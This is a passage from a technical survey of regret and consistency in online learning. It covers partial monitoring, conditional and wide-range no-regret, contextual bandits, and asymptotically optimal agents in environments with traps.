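| Action | Payoff if spam | Payoff if not spam | Signal if spam | Signal if not spam |
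|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spam" | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| "Not spam" | 0 | 1 | none | none |
| "Don't know" | 1 − c | 1 − c | "it was spam" | "it was not spam" |

The game is learnable because answering "don't know" lets the agent compare the other two actions. When it gives that answer, the agent records a score of +1 if the message was spam and −1 if it was not, divided by the probability of answering "don't know". In other rounds it records 0. This is importance weighting again, applied to a difference in payoffs, and it makes the score an unbiased estimate of how much more "spam" would have earned than "not spam".

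How fast regret grows depends on c, the points given up for this information. If c is above 1/2, "don't know" is never a best reply, since a guess can earn at least 1/2 against any known share of spam. The policy then loses points in proportion to m by asking m times, and about T/√m more because it is still uncertain about the share of spam. The total loss is smallest when m is of order T^(2/3), and it is then also of order T^(2/3).

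If c is between 0 and 1/2, asking is a best reply when spam and other messages are about equally common. The agent needs precise information mainly when two actions are nearly tied, and asking then adds little or no loss. Regret therefore grows only like √T.

The general theorem considers neighbouring actions, meaning two actions whose sets of distributions to which they are best replies share a border.

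| Class | Condition | Smallest guaranteed regret | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is a best reply to every distribution | 0 | c = 0 |
| Easy | The agent can compare neighbouring actions using only actions that are best replies wherever the two tie | √T | c above 0, up to 1/2 |
| Hard | The agent can compare all neighbouring actions, but only by also playing worse ones | T^(2/3) | c above 1/2 |
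| Hopeless | The agent cannot compare some pair of neighbouring actions | T | without "don't know" |

No finite game has a rate in between. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) introduced the four names and proved the result for most games with two outcomes. The 2018 theorem allowed for a logarithmic factor in the rate for easy games. Lattimore and Szepesvári removed it in 2019, according to *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023).

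The classes describe only how regret grows with T. Full information and bandit feedback are usually both easy, although the table for Exp3 shows how much they can differ in practice. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) reports that earlier bounds for easy games contained constants that could be arbitrarily large, even with few actions and outcomes.

The division into four classes also depends on the benchmark and on the game being finite. Under Rustichini's benchmark no game is hopeless, but Lattimore found a finite game in which regret grows like T^(4/7), which fits none of the four classes. He also shows that with the usual benchmark and infinitely many outcomes, regret can grow like T raised to any power from 1/2 to 1.

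Lattimore explains the exponents by how much regret the agent must incur to gain information. Suppose the agent, whatever it believes about the next outcome, can choose its probabilities so that its expected regret in that round, raised to the power λ, is at most a constant times the information it gains. For the smallest such λ, regret grows roughly like T^(1 − 1/λ). Easy games have λ = 2, hard games have λ = 3, and the game with exponent 4/7 has λ = 7/3. The result requires a finite number of actions. For a related class of games with a continuum of actions, *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) describes a full classification as an open question.

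## Can a policy exploit patterns and context, not just frequencies?

When heads and tails alternate in matching pennies, a Hannan-consistent policy may win only half the rounds, because its benchmark does not depend on the order of outcomes. Stricter benchmarks take patterns into account, but no policy can exploit every possible pattern at once.

### Sorting rounds into categories

Fudenberg and Levine proposed the criterion of conditional consistency for this problem. In advance, the agent chooses a classification rule that assigns each round to a category. The rule may use the date, the history and the agent's own current action, but not the outcome of the round. If it could use the outcome, the agent could put every round with heads in one category and every round with tails in another, and the benchmark would become perfect prediction.

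Let n_c be the number of rounds so far in category c, and f_c the empirical distribution of outcomes in those rounds. Then

conditional regret = (sum over c of n_c V(f_c)) − total payoff of the policy,

where V is the best-reply payoff, as before. A policy is conditionally consistent if its average conditional regret has an upper limit of at most zero, with probability one, against every outcome function. This implies Hannan consistency, because the best constant action is available in every category, so the new benchmark is never lower than the old one.

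In the alternating example, the agent can sort rounds by the previous outcome. Tails always follows heads and heads always follows tails, so the benchmark is winning every round. The same two categories work for the process in which each outcome repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, where the benchmark is winning 90 per cent of rounds instead of half.

To meet the benchmark, the agent runs a separate copy of a Hannan-consistent policy in each category. Fudenberg and Levine use smooth fictitious play with a constant amount of smoothing, which gives the property up to a small ε. Exponential weights with a decreasing learning rate gives it exactly. Its expected regret in category c is at most √(n_c ln N), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these bounds over m categories is at most

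√(m T ln N).

The average therefore tends to zero if m/T does, which is the condition Fudenberg and Levine impose. The number of categories may grow without bound, but only more slowly than the number of rounds. Against strict alternation, this policy's expected total loss is only about two rounds, however long play continues.

A longer memory requires many more categories. In matching pennies, an agent that sorts rounds by the last k outcomes needs 2^k categories.

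| Outcomes remembered | Categories | Bound on average conditional regret, T = 10,000 | Rounds until the bound is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.008 | 6,931 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.012 | 13,863 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.033 | 110,904 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.133 | 1.77 million |

In the extreme case where every round has its own category, the benchmark is the best action in each round, which in matching pennies wins every time. Against fair coin flips, every policy wins half the rounds in the long run, so its average conditional regret is 1/2.

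Categories can also depend on the action the agent is about to take. If the agent sorts rounds by its own action, conditional consistency rules out internal regret, since no action can then have a better replacement in the rounds where the agent used it. But this makes the policy circular, because the category determines the probabilities of the actions and the action determines the category. Fudenberg and Levine solve the circularity with probabilities p that satisfy

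p = sum over a of p(a) q_a,

where q_a is the distribution that smooth fictitious play recommends in the category that action a would select. Every q_a gives every action a positive probability, so the equation has exactly one solution.

They have no theory of which categories are best, but they show that the long-run guarantee can be had with little loss of payoff in the short run. For any deterministic policy and any ε, some conditional version of smooth fictitious play earns at most ε less than that policy, whatever the outcomes and however the agent discounts the future. For example, an agent with a hunch that outcomes tend to repeat can sort rounds by the last outcome and start each category with many imaginary observations in which the outcome repeated. At first it acts on the hunch. If the outcomes actually alternate, the real observations eventually outweigh the imaginary ones and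 the agent switches to predicting alternation.

### Countably many alternatives

A classification rule covers only the patterns the agent has decided to look for. Lehrer (2000), in *A Wide Range No-Regret Theorem*, compares the policy with a much larger set of alternatives. Each alternative consists of a replacement rule and an activeness function. The replacement rule specifies another action, which may depend on the history and on the action the policy has just chosen. The activeness function selects the rounds that count in the comparison. The policy has no regret against the alternative if, averaged over those rounds, it does at least as well in the long run as the replacements would have. This requirement applies only if infinitely many rounds count.

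Lehrer's criterion is stricter for rare events because it averages over only the selected rounds. Suppose an agent cares about rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These make up only 14 of the first 10,000 rounds, so a policy could lose all of them and still be conditionally consistent. Under Lehrer's criterion, it could not keep losing them if a constant action would have won.

Lehrer proves that for any probability distribution over alternatives, some policy has no regret against almost all of them, on every sequence of outcomes. If the distribution gives positive probability to each member of a countable list, the policy has no regret against any of them. One such list contains every strategy that a finite automaton (a machine with finitely many internal states) can carry out. Hannan's theorem is the case of one-state machines, which always play the same action, while strict alternation takes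 two states. The proof extends Blackwell's approachability theorem to infinitely many coordinates, one for each alternative.

Noguchi, in *Note on Wide Range No-Regret*, obtains the countable result from conditional smooth fictitious play. The agent lists the alternatives and begins with categories that separate rounds according to what the first alternative recommends. Later it adds the second, then the third, so the categories become finer. It moves from i alternatives to i + 1 only when the total number of categories used so far, including the new ones, is less than 1/i of the rounds played. The number of categories therefore grows slowly enough for conditional consistency, yet every alternative on the list eventually has its turn. With two actions, each new alternative can double the number of categories. In that case the agent takes account of nine alternatives after 10,000 rounds and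 only 15 after a million. (This version covers comparisons over all rounds. For selected rounds, Noguchi gives the recommendations different weights.)

The extension generally works only for countable lists. For example, the set of all infinite sequences of heads and tails is uncountable, and one of these sequences matches the outcomes exactly. A policy would have to predict perfectly, as it would with one category per round, to have no regret against all of them.

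Because there are only countably many computer programs, Lehrer's theorem provides a policy with no regret against every computable predictor. But *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) proves that no program can carry out such a policy. If one could, an opponent could run the same calculation, as with deterministic policies, and produce whichever side the policy is less likely to announce. The policy would then win at most about half the rounds on average, while a computable predictor would win them all.

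Leshem therefore considers a smaller class, the primitive-recursive predictors. Roughly, these are programs that set a limit on each loop's repetitions before the loop starts. They always finish, and a computer can list them all. Leshem's policy applies exponential weights to this list and adds new predictors gradually, with about 140 in use by round 10,000. Its average regret against each predictor tends to zero on every binary sequence. The policy cannot itself be primitive recursive. Every primitive-recursive predictor is wrong half the time in the long run on a certain computable sequence, but the error rate of a version of Leshem's policy with a suitably ordered list tends to zero on that sequence. Primitive-recursive programs can take astronomically long to run, so the result concerns what is computable in principle.

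### Outcomes from a stationary process

If the outcomes come from a stationary process, there is a definite limit to what any policy can earn. Assume also that the process is ergodic, which means that long-run frequencies are the same in every run. (A coin that lands once and then shows the same side forever is stationary but not ergodic.) For a process that began infinitely long ago, the highest possible long-run average payoff is

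E[ max over a of E( u(a, y) | the infinite past ) ].

The agent works out the probability of each outcome given the full history and plays a best reply. Averaging the payoff over possible histories gives V(p) for independent draws from p, 0.9 for a process that repeats its last outcome with probability 0.9, and 1 for strict alternation.

Algoet (1994), in *The Strong Law of Large Numbers for Sequential Decisions Under Uncertainty*, proved that this is the limit and that an agent can reach it without knowing the distribution. The upper bound holds because, given the history, no action has a higher expected payoff than a best reply to the conditional distribution of the next outcome. The differences between actual payoffs and their conditional expectations are martingale differences, so their average tends to zero. With probability one, therefore, no policy does better in the long run than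 one that always plays these best replies. Van Handel (2012), in *Ergodicity, Decisions, and Partial Information*, points out that this comparison needs neither ergodicity nor stationarity.

An agent that doesn't know the process has to learn the conditional probabilities, and it cannot tell in advance how much of the past matters. *A simple randomized algorithm for sequential prediction of ergodic time series* (Györfi, Lugosi and Morvai, 1999) solves this for binary outcomes by combining predictors with different memory lengths. Predictor k looks at the last k outcomes, finds every earlier place where the same string appeared, and predicts whichever outcome followed it more often. A predictor can miss a pattern if k is too small, but increasing k leaves it with fewer earlier matches to learn from. After 10,000 fair coin flips, a string of three outcomes has appeared about 1,250 times, but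 a string of 12 only two or three times.

The policy mixes these predictors by exponential weights, according to their recent mistakes. At rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on it resets the weights and doubles the number of predictors. On every binary sequence, its expected share of mistakes after n rounds exceeds that of the best predictor by at most

2.01 √((log₂ n + 1)/n),

which is about 0.076 after 10,000 rounds and 0.009 after a million.

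The last step is to show that the best predictor's error rate approaches the minimum. As k grows, the probabilities given the last k outcomes converge to the probabilities given the infinite past. Let ε_k be the probability that the two differ on which outcome is more likely. The long-run error rate of predictor k is then at most ε_k above the minimum, and ε_k tends to zero. Since the policy does as well in the long run as any fixed predictor, its error rate reaches the minimum with probability one. If only the last m outcomes affect the next one, ε_k is zero for all k ≥ m. In general, the speed of convergence depends on the process, so the theorem does not establish how long an agent must wait.

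A deterministic policy can also achieve this result, because a stationary process does not respond to the policy. Györfi and colleagues describe one that estimates the conditional probability and predicts the more likely outcome, but its estimators require unrealistic amounts of data. Their randomized policy keeps its regret bound even if the process is not stationary. Adding the two constant predictions to its list would also make it Hannan-consistent.

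If the agent doesn't fully observe the outcomes, there may be no policy that is best in almost every run. Van Handel gives an example, due to Weissman and Merhav, in which the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, a fair coin decides which comes first, and the agent never sees them. The agent states a number in each round and loses the squared error. If it always states 1/2, it loses 1/4 per round. If it alternates between 0 and 1, it loses nothing when it starts correctly and 1 per round when it doesn't, each with probability 1/2. Always stating 1/2 has the lower expected loss, but it does worse than alternating in half of all possible runs.

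Leshem extends the positive result beyond stationary processes. Suppose several independent ergodic sources take turns producing the outcomes, on a schedule that a primitive-recursive program could compute. Leshem's policy reaches the lowest possible long-run error rate for computable sources, without knowing the schedule or the sources.

### Competing with every rule from context to action

Agents often have relevant information before they choose. An online store, for instance, knows a customer's purchase history before it recommends a product, and afterwards learns only whether the customer bought that product. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which the agent sees a context x_t in each round t, chooses an action a_t and observes only that action's payoff.

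If there are few contexts, the agent can treat each as a category. But detailed customer records may never repeat exactly, so the agent also has to generalize from one context to another. Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning*, ask when a policy can compete with every decision rule π that maps contexts to actions, however complicated. The requirement is that, for each π,

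lim sup (1/T) × (sum over t of [ u_t(π(x_t)) − u_t(a_t) ]) ≤ 0 with probability one,

where u_t(a) is the payoff of action a in round t. The only restriction on π is that it must be measurable, which excludes rules too irregular for probability theory to handle. A policy is universally consistent for a given process of contexts if it meets this requirement whatever mechanism generates the payoffs.

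There are usually uncountably many such rules, so a policy can compete with all of them only under some assumption about the contexts. If the context in round t is just the number t, a decision rule can prescribe any sequence of actions, and competing with every rule is impossible, as it is with one category per round. But if contexts recur, or keep falling in the same regions, a countable list of rules can approximate the rest.

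Blanchard and colleagues use two conditions from earlier work by Steve Hanneke:

- C₂ holds if, whenever one divides the possible contexts into countably many regions, the number of regions visited in T rounds grows more slowly than T.
- C₁ holds if, for any sequence of sets of contexts that shrinks to nothing, the expected long-run share of rounds with contexts in those sets also shrinks to zero.

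C₁ is stricter than C₂, but every stationary process satisfies it, including independent draws from one distribution. The sequence 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, ... satisfies only C₂. It contains just 141 different contexts in the first 10,000 rounds, so it rarely visits a new region. But for every k, contexts of at least k eventually take up almost all rounds, so C₁ fails. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the two conditions differ essentially only in how they treat repetition. A process satisfies C₂ exactly when it satisfies C₁ after repeated contexts are deleted, with the deleted rounds still counted in T.

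### When payoffs follow a fixed mechanism

Suppose the distribution of payoffs for each context and action never changes. Blanchard and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many actions, and at least two, a universally consistent policy exists exactly when the contexts satisfy C₂. This condition is necessary even if the agent sees every action's payoff and the payoffs contain no noise. Seeing only the chosen action's payoff (bandit feedback) therefore doesn't reduce the range of context processes in which an agent can learn, although it may slow learning.

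In principle, each context process could require its own policy. Hanneke called a policy optimistically universal if it is universally consistent for every process for which some policy is. Such a policy exists when the payoff mechanism is fixed. It personalizes for contexts that have recurred often, running a separate bandit algorithm for each, and generalizes across the others, competing with a gradually growing list of decision rules over all their rounds together. It tests both strategies from time to time to decide how many repetitions a context needs before it gets its own algorithm. These tests are informative because the payoff mechanism stays the same.

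### Why adversarial payoffs rule out a single policy

The result changes if the payoff mechanism can vary over time. Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023), in *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits*, show that no optimistically universal policy then exists for finitely many actions and a continuum of contexts, such as the numbers between 0 and 1. This holds even if the payoff distributions change from round to round without reacting to the agent. If there are only countably many contexts, running a separate bandit algorithm for each one still succeeds under every C₂ process.

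In the proof, personalization and generalization conflict. Suppose 10,000 rounds have passed, most of them idle rounds in which every action gives a reward of 0. The next 1,000 rounds each bring a new context, chosen at random, and these contexts then recur in the same order nine more times. A safe action always gives a reward of 3/4. For each context, a single fair coin toss decides whether a risky action gives 1 or 0 on all ten appearances.

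Trying the risky action in a new context loses 1/4 of a point on average. If the agent tries it in all 1,000 contexts on their first appearance, it expects to lose 250 points by round 11,000, for an average regret of about 0.023 against always playing safe. It would more than recover this loss during the repetitions by using what it learned. But consistency requires average regret to stay near zero at all late times, including the middle of a stage. If such stages recur forever on a growing scale, with idle periods long enough to make earlier gains negligible, the average regret of an agent that keeps experimenting this much returns to about 0.023 in every stage. These contexts satisfy C₁, so a universally consistent policy exists for them, and an optimistically universal policy must also be consistent here. It must therefore reduce its experiments to a negligible share of rounds.

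The adversary waits until this has happened, then fixes one sequence of contexts and coin tosses that is bad for the policy. Over the 10,000 rounds of a stage, the policy earns about 3/4 per round, while a decision rule that lists the right action for each context averages 7/8. The difference is 1,250 points, or about 0.06 per round when averaged over the first 20,000 rounds. The adversary then starts again with more repetitions in each stage, and continues indefinitely. Allowing for the few remaining experiments, Blanchard and colleagues prove that expected average regret returns to at least 1/32 infinitely often.

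The resulting sequence of contexts is fixed, and the share of new contexts in it tends to zero. A policy that runs a separate bandit algorithm for each context would therefore be universally consistent on it. Any policy that succeeds on every C₁ process fails on some sequence of this kind, even though another policy would succeed on that sequence.

Strong guarantees are still possible despite this impossibility. Blanchard and colleagues note that one known policy, which only generalizes, is universally consistent under every C₁ process, even when payoffs depend on the agent's past actions. A single policy is therefore enough when contexts are independent draws or form a stationary process. They also show that for any fixed ε above zero, one policy keeps average regret to at most ε in the long run under every C₂ process, so the impossibility applies only when ε must be zero.

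| Feedback and payoffs (finitely many actions, continuum of contexts) | Context processes that allow learning | Does one policy work for all of them? |
|---|---|---|
| All payoffs visible, possibly adversarial | C₂ | yes |
| Own payoff only, fixed mechanism | C₂ | yes |
| Own payoff only, adversarial, regret up to a fixed ε | C₂ | yes |
| Own payoff only, adversarial, vanishing regret | all of C₁, but not all of C₂ | no |

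For payoffs that can depend on the agent's past actions, Blanchard and colleagues identify exactly which processes allow vanishing regret. In these processes, there is some rate at which the agent can include more and more repetitions of each context in the generalizing strategy and still satisfy C₁. A policy can achieve vanishing regret if it is given a suitable rate, but no single policy achieves it for all these processes without being given such a rate. Blanchard and colleagues leave open the exact condition for adversaries that cannot respond to the agent's actions.

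With full feedback, research has moved towards weaker assumptions and narrower benchmarks. Earlier work required contexts and correct answers together to form a stationary ergodic process. *Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses* (2022) shows that stationary contexts are enough, even without ergodicity and however the answers depend on the contexts.

It also matters whether the agent can keep learning. According to *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025), Hanneke proved in 2021 that no optimistically universal method exists for inductive learning, in which the agent must settle on a prediction rule after a finite amount of data.

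Recent papers also replace the set of all measurable rules with a chosen class of rules, and study which classes allow a single policy to learn whenever learning is possible. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) credits Hanneke and Wang with fully answering this question in 2024 for problems with two labels, and studies problems with more than two.

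## Can a policy be consistent when its actions change the environment?

Every benchmark so far changes only the agent's actions and keeps the outcomes that occurred. That comparison can mislead when actions have lasting effects, because a different early action might have changed later outcomes. Suppose the environment follows a fixed rule, unknown to the agent, in which each outcome can depend on all of the agent's earlier actions. A more natural benchmark is then the best policy for that environment, run from the first round. Whether an agent can match it depends mainly on whether the agent can undo the effects of its mistakes.

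### Traps

Two environments, A and B, each have actions 0 and 1. In A, choosing 0 in the first round leads to a payoff of 1 in every round, and choosing 1 leads to a payoff of 0 in every round. In B, the effects are reversed. Actions after the first round have no effect in either environment.

An agent that knows its environment earns 1 per round. Any other agent has to choose its first action before it has learned anything, so its probability q of choosing 0 is the same in A and B. It learns which environment it is in after one round, but its first action has already determined its later payoffs. Its expected average payoff is therefore q in A and 1 − q in B, so compared with the informed agent it loses 1 − q in A and q in B. These losses add up to 1, so every policy loses at least 1/2 per round, on average, in A or in B.

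*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls this example HeavenHell, and an earlier version appears in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. External regret captures little of the loss from a wrong first choice. Every action then earns 0 in every later round, so the agent's regret never exceeds one point.

Ignorance alone would not cause this problem. Suppose one action out of a million always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. A policy may fail 999,999 times before it finds the right action, but it can then repeat that action forever, so its average loss tends to zero.

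### Self-optimizing policies

A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if its average payoff in each environment converges to the highest long-run average any policy could achieve there. No policy is self-optimizing for the class containing only A and B.

Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a Bayesian agent is self-optimizing whenever some policy is. The agent gives each environment ν in a finite or countable class a positive prior weight w_ν, and the weights sum to 1. It then follows the policy with the highest expected total payoff over m rounds, averaged over the environments using these weights.

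The proof compares this agent with any other policy π. Let D_ν be the number of points by which π falls short of the best policy for ν over m rounds, and let B_ν be the Bayesian agent's shortfall. Since the Bayesian agent maximizes the weighted average payoff, it also minimizes the weighted average shortfall:

sum over ν of w_ν B_ν ≤ sum over ν of w_ν D_ν.

No shortfall is negative, so in the true environment μ

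B_μ ≤ (1/w_μ) × (sum over ν of w_ν D_ν).

Suppose π is self-optimizing, so D_ν/m tends to zero for every ν. These averages never exceed 1, and finitely many environments carry almost all the weight, so the weighted sum divided by m also tends to zero. Therefore B_μ/m tends to zero.

The factor 1/w_μ can be large. If π never falls more than 5 points short in any environment and the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1,000, the bound for the Bayesian agent is 5,000 points. That is only 0.005 points per round over a million rounds, but over 5,000 rounds it is 1 point per round, which is too loose to be useful.

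Hutter applies the theorem to Markov decision processes, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Hutter calls such a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. An agent can then learn the process by acting at random for the first m^(2/3) of m rounds, estimating the transition probabilities, and following the best policy for its estimates. Over a million rounds, it would explore for 10,000. Exploration adds at most 0.01 to the average loss per round, and the remaining estimation error adds a similar amount, up to a constant that depends on the process. In general, this added loss falls like m^(−1/3). HeavenHell is also a Markov decision process, but it is not ergodic, because no policy leads from one of its permanent states to the other.

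### How quickly an agent must be able to recover

An agent doesn't need an ergodic environment, where it can return to every state, as long as it can return to high payoffs. Ryabko and Hutter (2008) turn this idea into two conditions in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*.

An environment is recoverable if, after any finite history, some policy can still bring the upper limit of the average payoff up to the best possible level. It is value-stable if the agent can also recover quickly. Suppose an agent has played k rounds in any way at all and then learns what the environment is. For every ε > 0, it must be able to keep its loss over the next n rounds, compared with an agent that acted optimally from the start, to at most

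d(k) + εn,

where d(k) grows more slowly than k. The probability of a larger loss must have a bound that does not depend on the history and has a finite sum over all n. If d(k) = √k, for example, 10,000 bad rounds cost at most about 100 points afterwards.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difference between recoverable and value-stable environments. A building has infinitely many floors, and a machine on the ground floor gives the agent a reward of 1 each time it is used. The machines on all other floors give nothing, and each move takes one round. If the agent can move only one floor at a time, then after climbing for 10,000 rounds it needs another 10,000 to get back. This environment is recoverable but not value-stable. Adding a lift that returns the agent to the ground floor in one round makes it value-stable.

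| Condition on every environment in a countable class | What a single policy can achieve in all of them |
|---|---|
| Value-stable | The best possible long-run average payoff |
| Recoverable | An average that comes arbitrarily close to the best level infinitely often, but may fall well below it in between |
| Permanent damage is possible, but other losses are short-lived | At least the average that is still attainable after the worst finite history |

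The policy for value-stable environments acts on one hypothesis about the environment while testing others that would allow a higher payoff. In each test, it plays the best policy for the hypothesis being tested and rejects that hypothesis if it doesn't get the predicted payoff. Because recovery is quick, the tests have a negligible effect on the average payoff. The guarantee in the last row is useless in HeavenHell, because the worst history leaves the agent with a payoff of 0 forever.

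Ryabko and Hutter show why slow recovery can make learning impossible. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, action a always yields 1/2. In the basic environment, action b always yields 0. There is also one environment for every positive whole number s, in which b starts to yield 1 once the agent has played b more times in a row than it has played a in total, provided it has played a at least s times.

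An agent that has played action a 1,000 times must play action b 1,001 times in a row to find out whether this reward exists. To succeed for every s, it must repeat such tests forever, making them longer and longer. If it is in the basic environment, b accounts for more than half of all rounds at the end of each test, so the agent's average payoff repeatedly falls below 1/4, whereas always playing a would have earned an average of 1/2.

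Value-stability is sufficient but not necessary for a self-optimizing policy to exist. If the basic environment is removed from this class, such a policy exists even though none of the remaining environments is value-stable. However, the class must generally be countable. Environments that produce a fixed sequence for the agent to predict are all value-stable, but no policy can learn to predict every sequence.

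### Judging the agent from where it stands

Another approach is to disregard past mistakes. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) compare the agent after each history with the best policy from that point onwards. They define a policy's value as a weighted average of its future payoffs, discounted so that later rounds count for less. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value tends to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time tends to zero. The weak form allows the agent to keep making serious mistakes forever, provided that the fraction of time it spends on them tends to zero.

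Under either definition, an agent can ruin its prospects and still count as optimal. In HeavenHell, an agent whose own action has limited it to a payoff of 0 does as well as any policy could from that point on. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is unavoidable when an agent has to learn in environments with traps.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every deterministic computable environment, for any computable discounting scheme. Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of 1/2, "down" gives 0, and each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Whenever the agent is about to play down three times in a row, its value is at most 0.9³ × 1/2, or about 0.36, compared with a possible 0.5. A strongly optimal policy must therefore stop playing down three times in a row after some round T.

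Another environment is identical until round T. After that, the third consecutive "down" and every later "down" pay 1. The agent never discovers this, so its value stays at 1/2 or less. Always playing "down" would be worth at least 0.9², or 0.81.

Randomization defeats this argument, because the agent no longer has to stop exploring by a definite round. If it explores with probability 1/ln t in round t, the probability tends to zero, yet explorations of any given length still occur infinitely often. Such a schedule does not work in every environment, because it can miss events that become rare fast enough. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, solve the problem with a Bayesian agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more about its environment. With a suitable prior, there is only a finite amount to learn,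 so the probability of exploring tends to zero. Inq also makes a new random decision in every round of a long exploration, because if it committed to the whole exploration in advance, its value would drop sharply each time it started one.

Inq is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, if the agent does not become more and more farsighted. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal when round k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), which makes the agent increasingly farsighted. Half of the remaining weight at round t then lies beyond round 2t, so a reward that takes t rounds to unlock is worth having, but searching for such rewards takes up a constant share of the agent's life.

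With ordinary geometric discounting, a policy can explore much less often. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal policy starts to explore in round k with probability 1/k and continues for about ln k rounds, so it explores in roughly 50 of the first 10,000 rounds. Otherwise, it finds the first environment on a fixed list that fits everything it has seen and plays the best policy for that environment.

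If an agent can recover from its mistakes, doing well from its present position also means doing well from the start. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves this for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, and when the environment allows recovery, its average regret against the best policy tends to zero.

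### Exploration and irreversible harm

Asymptotic optimality can be a harmful goal in dangerous environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually brings about every event that remains within its reach. The proof assumes that the class of environments contains all computable ones, and that the true environment does not allow the agent's value to approach the maximum of 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then with probability one the agent either destroys itself or becomes "incapacitated", meaning that it loses the ability to do so.

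The proof first shows that a strongly optimal agent must try every computable plan with a fixed number of steps infinitely often in any recognizable situation that recurs forever. If the agent carried out such a plan only 20 times, some other computable environment would behave exactly like the true one until the 21st attempt, and then give a reward of 1 in every round forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both environments, so in the other one it would keep passing up a much better option.

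If every attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.7 per cent after 500. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents, but only for dangers that are accessible in a positive share of rounds.

The argument depends on the class containing environments in which another dangerous experiment brings permanently high reward. An agent that could rule out these environments in advance would have no reason to keep running such experiments.

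A Bayesian agent can stop testing an action that might still start to pay. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can always take a payoff of 0.5. Another action pays 0 at first but may start to pay 1 at some unknown time, and the agent initially thinks there is an even chance that it never will. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying this action in the first round is worthwhile. After a failed test in round 100, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that the action will never pay. Another test is then worth at most about 0.46, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent stops testing.

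Such an agent may miss a real opportunity, so it is not asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau proved this in 2010 for every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments. This does not contradict Hutter's theorem, which applies only to classes of environments that have a self-optimizing policy.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more often it lets the mentor choose its action. Otherwise it plays the best policy for its current beliefs. If Mentee's horizon is bounded, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, because a poor mentor may never demonstrate the best actions. The exploration is also only as safe as the mentor. Cohen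 and colleagues note that Vanessa Kosoy obtained a stronger result, with finite total regret, for processes with finitely many visible states and a mentor who always has some chance of choosing the best action.

### Known dynamics and changing payoffs

So far the environment's rule has been fixed. Yu, Mannor and Shimkin (2009), in *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*, study a problem closer to Hannan's, in which the payoff for each state and action can change arbitrarily from round to round. The agent knows the transition probabilities and sees the whole payoff function after each round. The benchmark is the best stationary policy, which chooses its action (or action probabilities) based only on the current state. When there is only one state, the benchmark is the best constant action.

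Yu and colleagues prove that average regret against this benchmark has an upper limit of at most zero, with probability one, under two assumptions:

- The payoff functions are oblivious.
- Under every stationary policy, the probabilities of the states settle down to a single long-run distribution from any starting state, at a rate that holds for all such policies. This rules out permanent traps.

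The agent could treat every deterministic stationary policy as a single action and use exponential weights, but with 20 states and three actions there are about 3.5 billion such policies. Yu and colleagues instead adapt Hannan's perturbed-leader method. Their algorithm divides time into slowly lengthening phases. At the start of each phase, it computes the long-run consequences of each action under the average of all past payoffs. During the phase, it adds fresh noise in every round and plays the action that looks best in the current state.

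The phases must be long because the distribution of states takes time to settle after the policy changes. The noise keeps the policy from changing too abruptly between phases. Expected average regret falls at a rate close to T^(−1/4). This is slower than the T^(−1/2) of an earlier algorithm by Even-Dar and co-authors, but the new algorithm computes a policy only once per phase. Other versions work when the agent sees only its own payoffs or does not know the transition probabilities.

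The assumption of oblivious payoffs is essential here, although ordinary external regret can vanish against reactive opponents. Suppose the agent repeatedly starts from a central state and moves either left or right, then returns to the centre. Payoffs arise only on the left and the right. An opponent watches which way the agent goes and then places a payoff of 1 on the other side. The agent always earns 0, yet with the payoffs held fixed, always going left or always going right would have earned at least about 1/4 per round. (Yu and colleagues add a small chance of staying in the centre, so that the process meets their condition on the states.)

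Randomizing does not protect the agent here, because the random draw determines where the agent will be in the next round, and the opponent sees the move before setting the payoff.

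## What happens when every player is Hannan-consistent?

In a repeated game, each player's environment consists of the other players, who may also be learning. A Hannan-consistent policy's guarantee still holds in this setting, because it covers every outcome function. If every player uses such a policy, the guarantees together restrict the group's long-run behavior.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

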